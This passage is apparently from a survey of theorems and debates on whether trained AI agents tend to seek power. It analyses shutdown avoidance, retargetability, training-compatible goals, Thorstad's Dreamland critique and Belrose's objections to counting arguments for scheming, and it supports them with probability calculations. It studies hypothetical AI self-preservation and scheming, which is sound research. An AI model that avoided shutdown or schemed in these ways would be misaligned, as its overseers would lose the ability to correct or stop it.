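The original power-seeking theorems assume optimal policies, which training rarely produces. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. The condition concerns procedures that choose among outcomes based on a parameter, such as a reward function. Such a procedure is retargetable from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes it favour the smaller set into one that makes it favour the larger set. The swap argument then works as before, with parameters in place of goals.

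The condition covers some procedures that do not maximise anything. For example, a procedure could take a number from 1 to 6 and choose death only when the number is 1. Changing the 1 to any other number makes it choose survival, so five of the six settings lead to survival. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because changing its parameter does not affect its choice.

Turner's earlier analysis of Montezuma's Revenge concerned rewards for items, but the game also provides an example with a learning algorithm. At the start, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the algorithm usually takes the action that has worked best so far, but on a fraction ε of trials picks one of these five actions at random. The chance that it never randomly picks a particular action in T trials is (1 − ε/5)^T. With ε = 0.1, this is 13 per cent after 100 trials and about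 two in a billion after 1,000.

After trying every action, the algorithm learns to choose the one with the highest reward. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, in each orbit, the reward functions that make it more likely to learn one of the other four actions than "down" outnumber those that do the reverse by at least four to one. The algorithm must respond to its rewards for this result to hold, but it does not have to be optimal.

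An agent's behavior depends as much on what its rewards are attached to as on how it learns. Suppose a game offers five first moves, and all but going down a ladder kill the player. An agent with a separate reward for each immediate action will usually choose a fatal move, because four of the five are fatal. An agent with rewards for later outcomes will usually go down the ladder, because it can reach more outcomes if it survives.

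Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable and so produce stronger power-seeking tendencies. Montezuma's Revenge shows why this is plausible. The game's rewards are so sparse that AI systems long struggled with it, and an algorithm that can't find its way out of the first room will stay there whatever the reward for leaving. A better algorithm can respond to rewards in later rooms. This is an argument about how training works, not a measurement of how often trained agents avoid shutdown.

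Retargetability does not solve the problem of counting all reward functions equally. Swapping rewards between states can still turn a smooth reward function into one that no designer would supply.

### Goals that fit the training data

A trained agent's goal might differ from the reward function its designers used. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The paper assumes that training selects each of these goals with equal probability.

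One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end are both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin in a later test, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in a new state, where it can shut down or continue. It cannot reach any state from training, and all rewards are at least zero. The agent receives the reward for shutdown once, but it can collect the reward of a state it keeps revisiting many times. Swapping these two rewards therefore turns a goal under which the agent shuts down into one under which it continues. The new goal fits the training data equally well, because the agent encountered neither state in training. If the agent is patient enough and can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, it avoids shutdown under at least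 n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals in each orbit.

The actual share is larger than the bound because shutdown gives its reward only once. Suppose the only alternative is one state, a step away, where the agent can stay forever. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying there is worth ten times as much as one visit. If both rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal only 5 per cent of the time, although the theorem allows up to 50 per cent.

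The assumption that rewards are never negative matters here. If both rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, shutdown is optimal half the time, because it lets the agent leave a state that would give it a negative reward at every step.

The result depends on permuting rewards freely among states outside the training data, so that training has no influence on which of those states the agent prefers. In a typical member of the resulting orbit (the set of reward functions produced by these permutations), a new state's reward is unrelated to how closely the state resembles ones the agent already values. In CoinRun, though, each of the two goals extends a simple rule to new levels. When a goal is smooth, the rewards of familiar states help predict those of unfamiliar ones, and swapping the rewards of two unfamiliar states can destroy that connection.

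### Smooth goals after training

A small change to the fork shows how large this effect can be. Suppose A, B and C are all unfamiliar and their rewards start out as independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 1, so A is best with probability 1/3.

Now add a familiar state with a reward of 2, which is two standard deviations above average, and a correlation of 0.8 with A. It has no correlation with B or C. Given this information, A's reward has mean 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, while the distributions for B and C are unchanged. The probability that A beats both is

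P(A is best) = E[Φ(X)²],

where X is Gaussian with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is below x. This comes to about 85 per cent. Before training, the agent usually preferred the branch with two outcomes; now it usually prefers the branch with one.

The effect weakens as A gets farther from the familiar state. Under the squared exponential kernel, a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to A being about two-thirds of a length scale away. The probability that A is best is 90 per cent at half a length scale, 72 per cent at one and 41 per cent at two. Beyond three length scales, the familiar state has almost no influence, and the probability returns to about 1/3.

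Enough different options can also outweigh familiarity. If A keeps its correlation of 0.8, about 12 independent unfamiliar outcomes on the right make the odds even. With 100, the agent goes right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent without the training information. A hundred similar outcomes would have much less effect.

If A is shutdown, this example assumes that shutdown resembles something rewarded in training. That might be true of an agent that earned rewards for stopping when asked, but many agents will have no such experience. Suppose instead that shutdown resembles nothing in training, while B and C each have a correlation of 0.8 with the familiar state and are otherwise unrelated to each other. The agent then avoids shutdown 96 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent when the three rewards are independent. If shutdown has a correlation of 0.8 with a state whose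 reward was −2, and B and C are unrelated to it, the agent avoids shutdown more than 98 per cent of the time.

Survival might also let the agent return to familiar states, a possibility that the theorem on training-compatible goals excludes. If one of those states has a reward of 2, and shutdown is a terminal state with an independent standard Gaussian reward, the agent will prefer returning to shutting down about 98 per cent of the time. Smoothness can therefore strengthen or reverse the tendency to avoid shutdown, depending on whether survival or shutdown leads towards what training rewarded.

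All of these figures depend on knowing the familiar reward. An agent's behaviour in training shows only which options it preferred, and many different reward values can produce the same preferences. The figures also depend on knowing how similar the new states are to the old ones. In CoinRun, if the goal depends on coins, a coin in the middle of a level resembles the states rewarded in training, but if the goal depends on distance from the end of the level, it doesn't. The training data fit both goals, so we can't tell from them which new states the agent will treat as similar to the old ones.

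## Which distribution of goals is the right one

How likely an agent is to go right at the fork depends heavily on the assumed distribution of goals. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but people disagree about which distribution a claim about "most goals" should use, and whether we can use such a claim to predict what a real agent will do.

*Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, by Turner, makes a related complaint about a debate from around 2019 between the researchers Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Anthony Zador. According to Turner, none of them realised that they should specify a task environment, state their beliefs about the agent's objective, and then debate the probability that seeking power is optimal or that training produces power-seeking. Those beliefs amount to a distribution over goals, so two people can agree on every theorem and still disagree about the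 risk.

### Ignorance as a reason for symmetry

Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome to another. Philosophers call this reasoning the principle of indifference. Gallow reaches it through Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent could have any goal. On this view, giving extra weight to familiar goals would project human desires onto an alien mind. Gallow therefore samples Sia's desires randomly, with independent values for different worlds.

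The orthogonality thesis implies only that an agent's intelligence doesn't reveal its goals. It leaves open whether the agent's training does. Gallow considers it a fair concern that training Sia for a task might make her more likely to want to do it, but he sets the concern aside.

Ignorance doesn't require independence either. Someone who knows nothing about Sia doesn't know whether she is easy to please. An observer who learns that she values ten worlds highly has reason to expect her to value an eleventh highly too, so the values are correlated from the observer's point of view. Tarsney instead assumes exchangeability, which allows this correlation.

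An observer who is certain that the reward is smooth can still have symmetric beliefs about the outcomes if they don't know which outcomes are similar. Suppose A, B and C lie on a line and the reward is so smooth that the best outcome is always at one end, with each end equally likely. If the observer considers each outcome equally likely to be in the middle, A is at an end with probability 2/3 and is then best half the time. A is therefore best with probability 1/3, as under independent rewards. Going right, to B or C, is best with probability 2/3. This falls to 1/2 if the observer learns that A is at an end, and rises to 1 if they learn that A is in the middle.

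The case for symmetry therefore depends on ignorance about the outcomes as well as the goal. Anyone who can describe what shutdown and survival would involve already knows something about which outcomes are alike, so they have to give up some of the symmetry.

### Similar worlds and trained goals

One reader of Gallow's draft agreed with its conclusion but not its argument, because they expected similar worlds to have similar values. For example, two of Gallow's grand worlds might differ only in which of two identical buttons Sia pressed, yet if her values for worlds are independent, her value for one is no guide to her value for the other.

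The same commenter objected more generally that the notions of a "randomly selected goal" and of "most goals" are "highly arbitrary at best and incoherent at worst". In this view, the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that the actual training procedure produces, and it is far from obvious that this distribution favours dangerous goals. Another reader compared counting arguments to a misuse of the no free lunch theorem, which shows that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Some people have wrongly concluded from the theorem that AI can't progress. Learning works because the problems we care about have patterns, unlike nearly all possible problems. The comparison is apt, since patternless goals are just as untypical of the goals anyone would train, but it doesn't show whether goals with patterns tend to lead to power-seeking.

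Gallow defended the distribution to a different critic, who doubted that the draft's models matched reality, by replying that the assumptions about rationality were standard expected utility theory, so any objection should be to the distribution. Gallow described it as the most natural choice, made in an attempt to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis by reading it in light of orthogonality. This is a reasonable way to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms, because the argument needs further premises if random desires produce only weak biases. But it doesn't show that trained systems will have desires distributed this way.

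Instrumental convergence need not be weaker when agents value similar worlds similarly. In a comment on Gallow's draft, Jeremy Gillen proposed a model with smooth goals. Its world consists of 1,000 numbers that change over a million time steps, and each agent's utilities for complete histories are drawn from a Gaussian process. Gillen expected the vast majority of these agents to gain more control early and use it later, but he did not calculate how many would.

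A simpler version supports Gillen's guess. Suppose utility depends only on the final state and is smooth enough to be close to a weighted sum of the 1,000 numbers. As in Gillen's earlier example, the technology takes one step and raises the size of each later edit from 0.01 to 0.1. The agent does best by pushing the number with the largest weight, w, in the right direction at every remaining step. Over T steps this gains 0.01Tw without the technology and 0.1(T − 1)w with it. The technology is therefore better for every such goal that isn't completely indifferent, provided the agent has at least two steps. Independent values could not give such a strong result. The result fails for goals with a nearby target. For example, an agent that wants one number to rise by exactly 0.03 can do this with three small edits but not with any number of large ones.

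The objection that the distribution should be based on training seems right if the aim is to predict what trained agents will do. But that distribution is hard to specify because there is no single training procedure. Architecture, data and the order of tasks can affect which goals an agent learns, so a forecast also needs probabilities for what developers will do. Researchers could train many copies of one agent from different random starting points, then test them where the candidate goals conflict, as in the CoinRun test with the moved coin. This would show how often each goal appears, but only for that set-up. Until someone measures the distribution, the objection removes a reason to expect dangerous goals but doesn't provide a reason to expect safe ones.

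In a discussion of *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, one participant defended the older claim that the vast majority of possible goals would lead to disaster. The participant thought the claim was justified given how people understood the problem at the time, and asked why it mattered that an AI's goal would not be drawn at random. It matters if the claim is used to estimate the probability of disaster. A more modest use is to show that a safe outcome needs an explanation. If nearly all possible goals are dangerous, something about training has to steer agents towards the exceptions. But this also applies to any competent behaviour, since nearly all possible chess programs play terribly and developers still produce good ones.

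### Dreamland

Thorstad tests counting with a thought experiment in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The experiment replaces the shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' toy environment of two small rooms with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem that predicted a tendency to avoid shutdown now predicts a tendency to enter Dreamland and stay there.

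Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad options. They can accept the prediction, but then teaching agents about Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike Dreamland's states are and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but argues that it abandons the argument from counting states. If an agent treats Dreamland much as it would treat a single shutdown state, we can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

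Correlated rewards make it possible to check how much the second reply gives up. In the following cases, every reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. "Near-identical" outcomes have correlation 0.99 with one another, and all other pairs are independent:

| Shutdown or Dreamland | Survival | Probability that survival is best |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Three unrelated outcomes | 75% |
| 100 unrelated states | Three unrelated outcomes | 3% |
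| 100 near-identical states | Three unrelated outcomes | 68% |
| One state | Three near-identical outcomes | 52% |
| 100 near-identical states | Three near-identical outcomes | 45% |

As Thorstad says, replacing shutdown with 100 near-identical states hardly changes the agent's behaviour. But the agent still prefers survival, because survival's three outcomes differ from one another. Even a million near-identical states in Dreamland would only lower the probability that it prefers survival from 68 to 61 per cent. A defender can therefore dismiss Dreamland and keep counting outcomes, as long as they are distinct.

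The last two rows show a drawback of this reply. Anyone who treats the states of Dreamland as near-duplicates must also ask whether the outcomes of survival are near-duplicates. As with the red and blue buses, the answer depends on what the agent cares about. Thorstad is right that this makes the theorems much less appealing, because they had seemed to need no information about the agent's goal.

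Survival plausibly does offer more variety. A surviving agent could rearrange the outside world in many ways, whereas every state of Dreamland leaves that world alone. For an agent that cares only about the outside world, Dreamland is one outcome however many states it has, and teaching the agent about it would change nothing. But an agent that cares about its own internal processes might value Dreamland. If it only wants to calculate digits of π, and can do so in Dreamland, it has a reason to enter, and Thorstad's easy remedy would work. Whether the remedy works therefore depends on which kind of goal training produces.

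### Reshuffled values and actual agents

Thorstad's other objection is that an orbit theorem describes what would happen if an agent's values were reshuffled, but the agent acts on the values it has. This objection would apply even if every outcome were distinct.

Thorstad gives the eight states of the toy environment the values 3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1, with the 3 assigned to shutdown. An agent with these values shuts itself down. There are 1,680 ways to arrange the same values among the states. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is strictly best in 321 of them and survival in 1,210, with ties in the rest. These counts don't change what the agent with the original values does.

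The count would matter if the agent could easily have had one of the other arrangements. A small change in its design or training might then have made it avoid shutdown, and developers who trained many such agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad considers this the most natural reading of the theorems but doubts that it is true of agents that can learn values.

To explain why, Thorstad imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, and robbing her, which Thorstad values at −100. Swapping the values would produce someone who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements, but this doesn't raise Thorstad's chance of becoming a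 criminal to three-quarters.

The weighted version of the swap argument makes this precise. If each swapped goal is a thousandth as likely as the original, the argument guarantees only a 0.3 per cent probability of criminal values when there are three possible crimes. A thousand crimes would raise the guarantee to a half, but only if each new swapped goal added its own probability to the total. Moral values usually don't work that way, because whatever makes a person object to robbery tends to make them object to blackmail and murder as well. Extra crimes, like the extra states in Dreamland, therefore add little to the chance that the person favours one of them.

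The street example favours Thorstad because upbringing deals directly with helping and robbing. But a powerful agent might face outcomes unlike anything in its training, and Krakovna and Kramar's argument about training-compatible goals concerns such cases. There, the agent could more plausibly have had the swapped values, although a preference for smooth or simple goals could still rule many of them out.

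Thorstad replies that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. That may well be right about what the agent would know, but the agent might know this without caring about it. Thorstad acknowledged this difference in 2024 by distinguishing moral understanding from moral motivation, and asked for an argument that agents would lack either. Neither side can show by counting goals whether an agent would have the motivation.

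Thorstad offers some evidence about trained systems. Simple agents have learned the wrong goals. One, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were abundant, then deforested new environments. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer and narrower as systems train on a wider range of situations. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it said it would not and gave the right moral reasons. Wider training gives a smooth goal more familiar states to build on, which supports Thorstad's expectation. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because a model that can state the objection to a hypothetical plan may still act differently when pursuing a goal over many steps.

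### Counting networks and counting programs

There is a similar dispute about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. One argument for expecting scheming is that many goals would lead an AI to do it, while few would make it behave well for the right reasons. The AI researcher Nora Belrose objects that "many" means nothing here until someone defines a measure, which assigns a size to each set of possibilities. There are infinitely many measures, and each needs a defence. Belrose suggests reading "there are lots of ways to do X" as saying that networks doing X have a high measure, which is an empirical claim that people can debate.

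One of Belrose's opponents replied that the argument was better understood as counting infinite strings of bits, read as computer programs, and was never about counting functions. Counting strings gives a very different result, because if a fair coin determines each bit, a program that needs k bits takes up 1/2^k of all strings, so simple programs get most of the weight.

This measure removes most of the guarantee that the swap argument provides. Suppose n different swaps turn a goal that favours the smaller branch into goals that favour the larger one. Naming one of the n swaps takes about log₂ n bits, so each swapped goal may have only 1/n of the original's weight. All n together then have about as much weight as the original, and the guaranteed probability of favouring the larger branch falls from n/(n + 1) to about 1/2. With 1,000 swaps, it falls from 99.9 to 50 per cent. If describing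 how to apply a swap takes another five bits, it falls to 3 per cent. The true probability could be much higher than the swap argument can now guarantee, since many simple goals, such as "reach state 612", favour the larger branch without being swapped versions of other goals.

Belrose thinks the bit-string version is irrelevant to neural networks because it describes an idealised learner that nobody can build. Belrose prefers a measure that comes from the networks themselves. Before training, a network's parameters are random, so the function it computes is random too. For very wide networks, this function is approximately a Gaussian process, and under weak assumptions it tends to vary slowly as the input changes. Belrose takes this as evidence against scheming.

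This gives smooth random functions a basis in how networks are built, which the examples with rooms and corridors lacked. It doesn't show that trained agents have smooth goals, because the Gaussian process describes the network's outputs before training, and an agent's output is usually an action or a prediction. A network whose actions change slowly between situations might be pursuing a goal whose rewards change abruptly between them, or it might have no goal.

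Belrose also considers whether a restricted form of the indifference principle could still justify counting. Belrose thinks the best candidate combines a principle from the philosopher Michael Huemer with "goal realism". Huemer would spread probability evenly only over the most basic possibilities, the ones that explain the others. Goal realism holds that a goal is a real thing inside an agent that explains its behaviour. Together they might justify an even spread over goals. Belrose rejects goal realism, but even someone who accepts it has to decide which facts about a goal are basic. If the basic facts are the rewards of individual states, the original counts apply. If they are weights on the concepts an agent uses to plan, the counts for feature-based rewards apply, and those can favour either branch.

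### Reward functions and learned goals

Turner originally thought that people can specify goals flexibly enough for the orbit results to matter in practice. If a designer's method can reward an agent for ending up in one room, it can usually reward it for ending up in another, so the swapped version of a plausible goal is often plausible as well. Turner also thought that the usual form of reward functions would favour power-seeking. They add up rewards over time, so an agent that survives can keep collecting reward. They also depend on what the agent observes, which gives it a reason to protect its own vantage point. Turner suggested, without proving it, that goals that favour seeking power might have most of the weight under a rule that prefers simple goals.

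The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed with this whole approach, arguing that the goals an agent might learn are very different from the reward functions people might train it on. With gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, it might be easy to produce agents that follow rules and hard to produce agents that plan for consequences. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then do well without seeking power. Turner answered that optimal behaviour was a sensible first approximation. Years later, Turner wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that not listening had been a serious mistake.

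Thorstad draws a similar distinction between the function that training rewards an agent for optimising and any functions the agent learns to optimise internally. A distribution over reward functions describes the first. The theorems can still apply to the second if the agent compares outcomes and picks the best, and Turner came to think this was their proper use. They don't apply to an agent that follows a rule such as "stop when asked" without comparing outcomes. Reshuffling rewards among outcomes wouldn't change that agent's behaviour, however smooth, sparse or independent the rewards were.
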